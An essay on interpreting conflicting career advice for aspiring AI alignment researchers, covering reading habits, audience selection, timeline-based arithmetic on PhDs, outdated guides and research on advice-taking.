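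Suppose that anyone who follows a guide changes their reading by 20 percentage points, or cuts it to zero if they have less than that to cut.

| Time spent reading now | After obeying "read less" | After obeying "read more" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 5% | 45% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |

A reader already at the optimum of 25% ends up 20 points away from it by following either mentor. A reader at 30% does read too much, but "read less" takes them from 5 points above the optimum to 15 points below it. If reading too much is as bad as reading too little by the same amount, a 20-point cut helps only people who start above 35%, and a 20-point increase helps only people who start below 15%. Everyone in between does better to ignore both mentors.

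Conflicting advice about how much to read is more informative to a reader who knows which students it was meant for. Telling people who spend 60% of their time reading to read less implies only that the optimum is below 60%, and telling people who spend 5% to read more implies only that it is above 5%. Both can be true. Each piece of advice leaves out how much the reader already reads, which, unlike temperament, can change within a week.

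### The mistakes that advisers say they are correcting

Some alignment researchers say which mistake their advice is meant to correct. In his interview, Perez said he had seen lots of junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, and that the alignment community strongly encourages this. He said much of the writing criticises other people's research directions, so a newcomer finds a good critique of an idea, gets discouraged, and decides to spend one to three months working out what to do. He wanted more people "on the margin" to think that an idea seems plausible and that they could test it with an hour of finetuning. He also told listeners to consider whether this advice applied to them.

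Henry Sleight, one of Perez's interviewers, worried about nearly the opposite mistake. He got nervous when Perez described losing faith in reading earlier work, because he considered not reading papers a classic attitude among alignment researchers from the rationalist community around LessWrong. They may both have been right, since Perez was complaining mainly about the mass of writing on alignment itself, while Sleight was thinking of research papers, including those from academics outside the field. The same newcomer could easily read too much alignment writing and too few research papers.

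In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth had different people in mind. He mentions a "giant pile" of grant applications from people with no model of how their proposal would help. He thinks many academics have learned to invent a story about how their research will benefit the world, and says his own undergraduate course explicitly taught this. So he tells newcomers to forget their existing clever ideas and start by asking what the important problems are.

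Some of the apparent conflict between Perez's and Wentworth's advice comes from differences between the people they were trying to help, though the two also disagree about working forward. Perez's advice is for juniors who have read so many objections that they hardly dare to start, while Wentworth's is for applicants who have started without asking why. Juniors who followed Wentworth's advice might spend another three months reading, and applicants who followed Perez's might add a quick experiment to a proposal that still has no purpose.

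In a comment on Wentworth's guide, Byrnes narrowed the audience further. He agreed that lacking a model of the main bottlenecks was a mistake for people trying to become full-time researchers on grants, but said that someone just starting to learn about the field or dabble in it obviously won't have a good model yet.

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda describes junior researchers who get stuck because they expect a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step too early. They feel bad when they don't have these, though he considers it normal to lack them during exploration. He recommends having a set of standard ways to look at the data, trying many experiments, and getting comfortable with hoping that something interesting turns up. He also warns against overcorrecting, because someone without a clear goal still has to prioritise whatever will teach them the most.

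Nanda also corrects two opposite mistakes in how people approach writing up results. Some see it as a waste of research time and leave it to the last minute, so he typically tells his students to start a month before a conference deadline. Others focus from the beginning on getting a paper accepted, and choose questions that look good instead of ones that matter. Quoting only one of these passages could make Nanda seem to contradict an adviser who agrees with him completely.

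Nanda and Smith wrote an older guide, *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, to correct people's fear of starting at all. They wrote that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need, and hoped that their list would be unintimidating. The same reassurance would make little sense for someone who is overconfident.

These statements are good evidence that advisers write with a particular mistake in mind, but weaker evidence of how common each mistake is. Perez mostly sees people who want to work with him. Wentworth said in the comments that he generally doesn't evaluate grant applications, so he probably knows about them second-hand.

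The mistakes advisers are trying to correct in their audiences also explain much less of a disagreement when the advisers state an amount, as Nanda and Benson-Tilsen do on how long to persist. Their two figures would be just as far apart if we knew what their students used to do.

### When a correction reaches the wrong people

A mentor can tell one student to read less and another to read more, but a published guide gives every reader the same correction, including those who never made the mistake.

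*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, by a writer then on contract to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a correction that misled some readers. The organisation advises people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours' early emphasis on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate a lot of the money, helped give many people the impression that the movement was about little else. The organisation pushed back hard against this impression, and some readers, especially those who had never had it, concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone. 80,000 Hours still considered it the best option for a substantial number of people.

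Repetition made this worse, because people who followed the organisation closely heard the correction again and again, while many of those who needed it read about effective altruism perhaps once a year.

80,000 Hours pushed back partly by talking about "talent gaps". Some people took this to mean that any generally capable person could fairly easily get a job at an effective altruism organisation. That was false, so 80,000 Hours had to publish another correction, which didn't help as much as it might have hoped. This account is one insider's impression and not a survey of readers, but the insider was about to join 80,000 Hours full-time and had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

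### Readers who choose the advice they like

Readers also choose their advisers, and may choose those who tell them to do more of what they already do. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander developed this argument in *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014), from an idea in his essay *All debates are bravery debates* (2013).

He assumes that a lot of advice helps some people while others need the opposite. For example, some people need to stop being so hard on themselves, and others need to stop making excuses. He then asks who joins a group that promotes one side. His main example is Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, which defends selfishness. It might attract people who neglect their own needs and help them, as it had helped a friend of his. Or it might attract people who are already too selfish and make them worse, while those it could have helped join a charity group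 and become even more self-sacrificing.

Alexander thinks the second outcome is usually more common, because people find it easier to join a group that celebrates their inclinations than one that demands they fight those inclinations. He worried about his own blog for the same reason. He was 99% sure that the average person paid too little attention to the biological causes of social behaviour, but much less sure that his average reader did.

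So he wondered whether people would be better off automatically reversing any advice that tempted them, unless somebody had given it to them personally. He doubted that this would work literally, and suggested a checklist instead:

1. Is it plausible that about as many people need this advice as need the opposite?
2. Did you put yourself in the audience, for example by being a fan of the blog that published it?
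3. If so, consider the opposite advice at least as seriously in your own case.

Alexander's evidence is anecdotal, but it's easy to see how this could happen with research guides. Someone who loves coding and finds papers dull will enjoy being told to run experiments. The commenter who warned about the financial risk of independent research was worried about people who long for the lifestyle they imagine, and had at times been one of them. Wentworth's enthusiasm would appeal most to these people.

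One such correction also seems to have reached someone who needed it. A commenter on Nanda's programme for beginners, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, admitted to reading and thinking too much about whether they were doing the right thing. They would follow links until they found an article recommending something else, consider doing that, and then find another article. They welcomed the programme's push towards action.

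This person's habit suggests a reason advice to read less might reach the right audience. People who read too much are probably overrepresented among a guide's readers, and those who read almost nothing will rarely come across a guide telling them to read more. For this question, that effect could outweigh the one Alexander describes.

### When reversing advice backfires

Whether a reader should reverse a piece of advice depends on how common the mistake is and who chooses to read the advice. Suppose 1,000 newcomers include 500 who read too much and 500 who read too little. A guide recommending less reading appeals more to people who already dislike reading, so perhaps 60% of those who read too little will read it, but only 20% of those who read too much. The guide then has 300 readers who need the opposite advice and 100 who need it as written, so a typical reader should reverse it.

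Now suppose that 900 newcomers read too much and 100 read too little. With the same percentages, 180 readers need the advice and 60 need the opposite, so a typical reader should follow it. In general, the odds that a reader needs the advice are

> (people who make the mistake ÷ people who make the opposite one) × (share of the first group who read the guide ÷ share of the second who do)

If people who don't need the advice are three times as likely to read it as people who do, and the mistake it corrects is as common as the opposite mistake, the odds that a reader needs it are 1 × 1/3, or one to three. If the mistake is nine times as common as its opposite, the odds are 9 × 1/3, or three to one. Reversing the advice hurts more readers than it helps whenever the mistake is more than three times as common as its opposite. Alexander's extreme example is Russian roulette, which hardly anyone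 needs to be told to play more. None of these guides includes a count of how many newcomers read too much or too little, so readers have to guess how much more common one mistake is than the other.

Several of Alexander's readers pointed out that his rule applies to itself. One thought that the blog's audience already had an unhealthy attachment to critical thinking. That reader expected them to enjoy being told to distrust appealing advice and to become even more self-critical, while the people who needed the suggestion would never hear it. This doesn't refute the checklist, which only asks people to consider the opposite of the advice they hear. But someone who already second-guesses every decision should probably be slow to adopt it.

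Another reader saw that the rule could be used as an excuse. Someone who dislikes a piece of advice can decide that it was secretly tempting and do what they wanted anyway. A newcomer who hates writing could dismiss Nanda's advice about early drafts this way.

It's also not always clear what the opposite of a piece of advice is. A commenter, Jeff Kaufman, proposed noticing which way the advice pushes and going the other way. Somebody replied that people are often choosing between X and "the rest of the alphabet". Kaufman's method works for "read less", but the opposite of switching projects every two weeks could be staying with one for a year or running three at once.

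### Naming the mistake

Advisers could spare readers some of this guesswork. Someone on LessWrong proposed that an adviser start from the naive view of the subject, count the corrections made since, in either direction, and tell readers which one they are getting. On this account, people with the naive view need the first correction, people who overreacted to that correction need the second, and the most accurate view may be the one that the fewest people need to hear.

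Perez went from reading a lot to reading little to deciding by topic, which fits this quite well. His closing advice to try things is the first correction. His remark that he would tell collaborators working on attacks against image models to read more is closer to the second.

Corrections are harder to count when newcomers start with different habits. Someone with a mathematics PhD may begin by reading everything, while a software engineer may begin by building something. The same advice would then be the first correction for one and the second for the other.

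Another LessWrong discussion was about why advisers so often miss the problem. Its example is a fast runner who once got past a plateau by adding high-intensity training, and recommends this to a slower runner who is already training too much. The fast runner is asking what would have helped them instead of what would help the slower runner. Perez may be doing something similar, since he himself once spent a month reading. Advisers could list the ways their advice might go wrong, but one worry in the same discussion was that a broad audience would then think the adviser was unsure.

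### Asking for an amount

A reader can try to find out whom the adviser had been mentoring. Some advisers say so, as Perez does in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. If the adviser is available, it's more useful to ask what their last few students were doing wrong than to ask whether the advice applies to everyone.

It also helps to ask "how many hours?" instead of "more or less?" One of Alexander's readers suggested that advisers describe a target instead of a direction. Another, Daniel Speyer, liked that the Talmud often gives actual numbers, because people can tell which side of a number they are on even if it is somewhat arbitrary. He tried to come up with numbers for Alexander's examples and mostly couldn't.

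Research advice can often be put into numbers, which helps readers judge whether they are making the mistake it warns against. Perez, for instance, advises junior researchers against splitting their time between projects. He roughly estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes almost nothing, because keeping up with the meetings, papers and code takes up the time, while one who spends 30 hours contributes about 10 hours' worth of work. By these figures, 40 hours split equally between two projects would achieve almost nothing, while 40 hours on one would achieve at least 20 hours' worth. Someone who spends 35 hours a week on one project and five on another can see that the five hours are probably wasted.

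Readers also need to know how long a week the adviser has in mind. Ten hours of reading is a quarter of a full-time week, but it's more than the total time of someone who studies alignment for eight hours a week in the evenings. A recommended number of hours is useful only to readers who know how much they already read. Someone who feels they read too much could record their hours for two weeks before deciding whether to cut them.

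## Timelines, urgency and the date a guide was written

The value of reading, a doctorate or a year spent exploring depends partly on how long the researcher will have to use what they learned. In AI safety, "timelines" are beliefs about how soon AI systems will reach some very high level of capability. Two advisers who agree about everything else can give opposite advice on a researcher's training if one expects such systems in five years and the other in thirty.

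### How long training takes to pay off

Suppose an untrained researcher produces one unit of useful work a year, and *T* years remain in which such work will be useful. Training takes *k* years, during which the researcher produces nothing, and multiplies their later output by *g*. Someone who starts work at once produces *T* units in total, and someone who trains first produces *g*(*T* − *k*). So training pays if

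> *g*(*T* − *k*) > *T*

which rearranges to

> *T* > *gk*/(*g* − 1)

A five-year PhD that triples a researcher's yearly output increases their total output only if more than 7.5 years remain, and one that doubles it needs more than 10. The table applies the same formula to shorter investments. The output gains here and in the table are all invented.

| Investment | Output afterwards | Pays if more than this remains |
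|---|---|---|
| One month of reading | 1.2 times | 6 months |
| One year of exploring | 2 times | 2 years |
| Four years of exploring | 2 times | 8 years |
| Five-year PhD | 2 times | 10 years |
| Five-year PhD | 3 times | 7.5 years |

Benson-Tilsen's idea of paying newcomers to investigate alignment from scratch for one to four years covers the second and third rows. Whether such funding makes sense depends heavily on timelines. But a month of reading is worthwhile on all but the shortest timelines, so timelines probably don't explain why Perez and Wentworth disagree about reading.

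The formula slightly undervalues PhDs because students do research during them. If a student produces useful work at half the normal rate, a PhD that triples later output needs only 6.25 years to make up for the lost output, and one that doubles it needs 7.5.

### When nobody knows how much time is left

A researcher has to decide without knowing *T*. Suppose it is equally likely that 3 or 20 years remain, and that the PhD takes five years, during which the researcher produces nothing, and triples their output afterwards.

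| | 3 years remain | 20 years remain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 3 | 20 | 11.5 |
| PhD first | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |

The PhD gives almost twice as much on average, even though it's useless half the time. But this treats a unit of work as equally valuable in both cases. Someone might think that work matters more if powerful AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If work in the short case counts *w* times as much, starting now is better when

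> 1.5*w* + 10 > 22.5

so *w* must be more than about 8.3. Two people with identical timelines can therefore still disagree about the PhD, because one thinks early work counts five times as much and the other thinks it counts ten times as much.

How large *w* has to be depends on the odds.

| Chance that only 3 years remain | Starting now wins if early work counts more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33 times as much |
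| 50% | 8.3 times as much |
| 80% | 2.1 times as much |
| 90% | 0.9 times as much |

Someone who is 80% sure that only three years remain has a median estimate of three years, which is shorter than the PhD. If early work gets no extra weight, they should still do the PhD, because it gives 9 units on average, compared with 6.4 for starting now. This is one reason to agree with *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, in which a career adviser tells readers not to pay too much attention to median estimates.

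Whether a factor of 8.3 is plausible depends on how fast the alignment field grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. Suppose the alignment field grows at 10% a year, and the value of one person's work is inversely proportional to the field's size when powerful AI arrives. The field would be about 5 times as large after 20 years as after 3, so one person's work would matter about 5 times as much if AI arrived in 3 years. That is less than 8.3, so the PhD would be the better choice. With growth of 15% a year, the field would be about 11 times as large, and starting now would be better. Hardly anyone can forecast a field's growth over 20 years precisely enough to know which of these rates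 to use.

Forethought also gives reasons to focus on longer timelines. They leave more time to train people, raise money and understand the problem, and they give governments more warning. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover will be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is fully automated by 2027, mainly because a faster transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. So, leaving aside how likely each timeline is, a researcher should focus on the shorter one only if they could reduce the risk of a takeover by at least 30 to 50% more there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. Many readers of research guides are newcomers who need several years of training first, so this argument for urgency applies least to them.

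### Advice about doctorates and quick entry

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave recommends a PhD as the default for people who want to become a "research lead", someone who develops new research agendas and decides how to respond to results. For people who mainly want to run experiments well, he recommends working as a research engineer on a great team, where they will learn to implement ideas faster than they would in a PhD.

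His main argument is that a good mentor can quickly sense whether an idea is promising, whereas testing it might take six months. A student who proposes an idea every week can therefore learn from dozens of judgements in the time one project takes. He thinks independent researchers usually miss out on this feedback, though the loss may be modest in fields with fast experiments, such as mechanistic interpretability.

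Gleave also explains how his advice depends on timelines, which many advisers leave out. He says it typically takes about five years to become a research lead, so this path looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. It looks much stronger with ten years, because about five would remain to use the skills. By the formula, a PhD that doubles output only breaks even at ten years, so his judgement makes sense only if the PhD more than doubles output or the student does useful work during it.

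Universities also add a delay. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, pointed out that people who applied then wouldn't start until about September 2025. On the same calendar, someone who applies in late 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and finish a five-year PhD in 2032.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* was written by someone who started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. They say a PhD can still be the right choice, and they are less confident that their reasons apply in other countries. Their quitting also shows that a student can leave if the world changes, so the calculation's zero for the short-timeline case is slightly pessimistic.

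*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) argues that the decision depends mostly on how well a particular person suits a particular PhD. But the adviser thinks a PhD done purely to build skills looks worse if timelines are very short, and that it's harder to work on the best models at a university than at a company. Many jobs don't require a PhD, so the adviser considers it a clearer mistake to start one before checking whether you can get one of those jobs without it.

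Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, discussed the same choice in a podcast the organization recorded in May 2026. He described three scenarios in which AI systems automate AI research within a couple of years, they do so in the early 2030s, or progress from current methods plateaus, perhaps for decades. He presented the case for acting as if the first were true, since the world would be least prepared for it. But someone who has just started college may not have graduated by then, and after ten years of building a career in government they might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much.

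Todd concluded that young people should generally plan for the middle scenario and that established people can focus on the short one. This advice is sensible, but his example doesn't quite fit it. Ten years from 2026 is later than the early 2030s, so the student would still be too late for the middle scenario unless much of the gain came well before then.

Todd also said that people can get into many useful roles in a couple of months, and Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, points listeners to an article called "How to get into AI safety in 3 months". Both this and Gleave's five years can be right, because Todd was talking about operations, communications and policy, while Gleave was talking about leading research. A reader who has seen only one of these estimates could easily get the wrong idea of how long it takes to "get into AI safety".

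The philosopher Toby Ord makes the most detailed case for long projects, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His examples include PhDs, foundational research, new organisations and new fields, which all take years to have an impact. He says shorter options beat most of these over three years. But he thinks there is only about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an impact keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He used to think he had no time to write another book, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

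Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for timelines. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. By the same estimate, about half of these people should switch, so advice against long projects would often be right too.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, another post from 2023, offers an exercise for making this decision. Readers write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate the impact of each plan, multiply it by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result. The exercise is meant for people who come to expect AGI soon and drop everything, though they may lack the experience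 to achieve much if it does arrive soon.

The method can exaggerate the difference between plans, because it counts each plan only in the scenario it was designed for. In the example with equal odds, starting now would score 1.5 and the PhD 22.5, a ratio of 15 to 1 in favor of the PhD. But someone who starts now also produces 20 units if 20 years remain. Counting both scenarios for both plans reduces the ratio to about 2 to 1.

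### The forecasts disagree, partly about different events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the best-known short timelines. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

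In November, the group published a shorter timeline for a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all now expect this to happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

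They changed their minds mainly because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues say their modelling may contain errors because they wanted to publish quickly, but they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusion.

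Other forecasters expect much later dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord himself uses yet another milestone, transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

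| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil, cited by Ord in 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

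Ord gave the same median in an August interview with Robert Wiblin, but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Recent experience counts somewhat against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. But progress could slow down later, so someone who was wrong about those 18 months could still be right about 2045.

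The short forecasts are also unstable. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's group had moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to around the early 2030s. By November, the group expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. Between those two forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their main method had "huge weaknesses". It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to an automated coder. A student who changed plans with every update would have had reason to apply for a PhD in January and withdraw by November.

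### Why a forecast date isn't the end of useful work

Using one of these dates directly as *T* would be a mistake. An automated coder replaces software engineers, but a company could still need people to choose research questions and interpret the results. If automated coders arrive in 2 years and human research remains useful for 8, someone who set *T* to 2 would reject the PhD. With *T* at 8, a PhD that triples output gives 9 units, compared with 8 for starting now.

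Even a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily make people useless. The definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI, and a team with both might do better than either. Human judgement could stay valuable longest where answers are hard to check, as in much conceptual research. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected automated coders somewhat sooner than Lifland did but AI at the level of top experts somewhat later, which would leave a longer gap between the two.

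Human work might also lose much of its value before these dates. Companies could make the important decisions early, and later research could not influence them. Or AI could do most of what a PhD teaches, which would reduce *g*. If a PhD multiplies output by only 1.5, it takes more than 15 years to increase a researcher's total output.

AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work is a milestone closer to the end of most human research. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast of when this will arrive among American presidential terms. The forecast predates the November update, but it shows how wide a range of dates even a famously short timeline can cover. The years remaining in the table below are rough assumptions, and the last two columns use the PhD that triples output.

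| Arrival | Kokotajlo's chance | Years remaining | Start now | PhD first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Next term | 35% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The term after that | 13% | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Later | 24% | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Average | | | 8.1 | 12.4 |

So the PhD would be the better choice even on these odds, although it would give nothing 63% of the time. Almost all of its value comes from the 24% chance of a late arrival. Starting now would be better if work in the first two cases counted about three times as much as work in the others, which is much easier to believe than 8.3 times.

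Short timelines alone are therefore a weaker argument against doctorates than they first appear. An adviser who opposes a PhD because timelines are short must also think that early work matters more than later work, that a PhD helps less than assumed, or that timelines are very unlikely to turn out long. Advisers who say only "timelines are short" leave readers to guess which of these they believe.

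### How guides go out of date

A guide's publication date can make its advice wrong even if nobody has changed their mind about timelines. Perez, for example, has changed his mind about reading twice. If he had published a guide before, between and after those changes, readers would now have three guides by one person that contradict each other.

Balesni, who interviewed Perez, attributed the latest change partly to Perez's greater experience and partly to the growing literature. He said that by 2024, someone starting a project could find dozens of relevant posts and papers, including work on AI control and tests of what models can do and tend to do. Perez saw direct use in a lot of earlier work on adversarial robustness and some of the work on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

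The same thing happened to his advice on working forward. Around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, few alignment researchers studied language models and easy results were plentiful. Perez could try something for a day or two and find the beginnings of a paper. He thought this opportunistic style suited an area less once people had found most of the easy results.

By 2024 he had given a second reason for working backward, that the problems had become more urgent. He expected that people would soon be able to use jailbroken models to do serious harm, so researchers had to solve some problems before others. Here a belief about dates did change his advice, pushing him towards starting from the problem, which Wentworth recommends for a different reason.

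The comments on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* include another piece of advice that depends on the year. One commenter described the "swamp", where researchers get stuck because a project needs some technique to work and every attempt has failed, and recommended testing as many ideas as possible. Someone replied that people who study language models should rarely be in a swamp, because the models improve so fast that there are usually easier results elsewhere. The reply is good advice only while there are more new things to study than people to study them.

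The specific details in Perez's guide go out of date fastest. He suggests switching from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and one reader found that a link to advice on training settings no longer worked. But his reason for the switch, that a smaller model gives results sooner, doesn't depend on which models exist. His emphasis on implementation speed may be more dated than that reasoning, now that AI agents do so much of the coding.

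Wentworth's 2021 guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, contains both kinds of advice too. He called the Long-Term Future Fund the best grantmaker for independent alignment research. He said its application took a few hours at most and usually got an answer in under a month, and guessed that the fund paid a large majority of people who could clearly explain the important problems and how they would solve them. He also told postgraduates and adjunct professors that they could probably earn more as independent alignment researchers. These statements described one fund at one time and are not a good reason to quit a job now.

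By late 2024, newcomers faced more competition. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* described the AI safety job market as "very competitive" and reported that many people finished programmes such as MATS without good, concrete plans for what to do next. It recommended a PhD over independent research in many cases, nearly the opposite of Wentworth's advice to people with similar skills.

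A field can be hard to enter even when it has plenty of money, if it is short of experienced people and most applicants are beginners. In January 2026, Forethought expected that if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, the AI safety community would be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but short of people who could use the money well. Wentworth's funder had complained of something similar.

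Readers also question whether career guides are still current. A commenter on *AI safety researcher career review* had heard from several people that part of it might be "less true today", and suggested saying more about what someone gives up by starting a PhD now, given plausible timelines.

### Urgency as a way of working

A researcher may work very fast despite having long timelines, or slowly on one hard question despite having short ones. Perez's guide, for example, gives reasons for urgency that would hold even if powerful AI were 50 years away. He says that "hard work pays off a lot" in highly experimental research, because more attempts give more chances of success. Researchers who run many experiments also get better at choosing them, and they stay motivated because something works more often.

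Next in the guide, Perez advises researchers to "work sustainably", which he considers really important. He says that many researchers burn out or come to dislike their work, partly because it is hard and its goals are vague. They can avoid this because, unlike people who build products, they usually have no immediate deadlines. He has often increased his own hours over months or years, and only when it felt comfortable. He also thinks most of the people he works with don't rest enough when they are ill.

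A reader who quoted only half of Perez's advice could make him sound like an advocate of either long hours or caution. He reconciles the two by counting productive hours, which in empirical research often means time spent coding and running experiments. He says it's often easier to make existing hours more productive than to work more hours.

Short timelines give less reason to overwork than people might expect. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for a year, burns out, and does nothing for the next six months. Over those 18 months they average 40 hours a week, the same as a colleague who worked 40 hours throughout. The longer hours get more done only if the deadline falls before the 18 months are up, and the researcher would have to be fairly sure of that. Ord thinks the time remaining could be anything from a few years to a century, and says that people are in a race without knowing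 whether it is "a sprint or a marathon".

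## How much weight a single guide deserves

Most newcomers give more weight to a guide if a successful researcher wrote it. Because of survivorship bias, the researcher's success is weak evidence that their habits work. But successful people might still give better advice than others, for example because they understand the work better.

When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had achieved so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck". He had entered interpretability when it was tiny and exciting, and people in a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members very quickly.

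### Whether better performers give better advice

In *Tips From the Top*, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2022) ran a series of studies with 8,693 participants to test whether the best performers give the best advice. Their main task was Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can in a grid of 16 letters.

In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, more than 1,100 people played three rounds of a game and then said whose advice they would like. They strongly preferred advice from the best players.

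In the second study, 100 people played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated it. The best players thought they had given the best advice. The researchers then recruited 2,085 new players and randomly assigned them to get advice or no advice. Those in the advice group played one round, read advice from a randomly chosen adviser, and played five more. They did better after reading it, but the best players' advice helped no more, on average, than anyone else's. A study with darts gave similar results.

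People who got advice from the best players still thought it had helped them more, though they knew nothing about its author. The researchers ran two further studies to find out why. Two assistants who didn't know the hypotheses rated the advice on seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and actionable it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and it didn't correlate with how much the advice actually helped.

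Levari and his colleagues suggest that skilled people may no longer think consciously about the basics, or may not be good at explaining them. The best players may also have given more advice than anyone could use. This last possibility matters for research guides because they tend to be long. A reader who can take up only three new habits this month gains little from a guide that recommends forty, even if they all look useful.

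The studies have clear limits. In *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, Young (2022) points out that the researchers didn't test whether longer advice would have helped over a longer period. She also reports that they distinguish advice on how to do something from advice on what to do. A billionaire investor may be unable to teach investing, but their tips on what to buy may still be useful. A researcher who explains their methods badly might likewise know which problems are promising, but most alignment researchers have no equivalent of investment returns that anyone can check.

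A bigger difference between these studies and research advice is how much experience the advisers have. Those in the second study had played only six rounds, or about six minutes, so even the best of them was a talented beginner. Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers and has had time to see mistakes that no beginner would know about. The studies are a good reason not to rank experienced advisers by their fame, but a much weaker reason to think that an experienced researcher advises no better than a novice.

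### How people use advice

Psychologists usually study advice by asking for numbers. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of the advice is

> (final estimate − initial estimate)/(advice − initial estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. In his sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser guesses 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so each guess is off by more than 35 years, but their average is off by less than two because one guess is too late and the other too early.

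Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27. At that weight, the student in the example would move from 1905 to about 1885 and still be off by 16 years. On average, 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight, even though they were competing for an accuracy bonus. Students who knew more gave it less weight.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. They also found that advisers quickly get a reputation, and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that people in their study gave poor advisers a weight of 0.26 and good advisers 0.52.

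The way an adviser is described also affects how much weight people give the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested a good one. If an impressive description is a poor guide to the quality of the advice, as it was in Word Scramble, some of this adjustment is misplaced.

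Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. This is probably only part of the reason. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, people averaged two estimates when both came from others, but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own. Neither access to reasons nor a high opinion of oneself adequately explained the difference.

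Discounting advice may also be more sensible than laboratory experiments suggest. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but that outside the laboratory, trusting people too much can go very badly. Few research advisers set out to mislead anyone, but many want more people to work on the kind of problem they work on.

### When to average and when to choose

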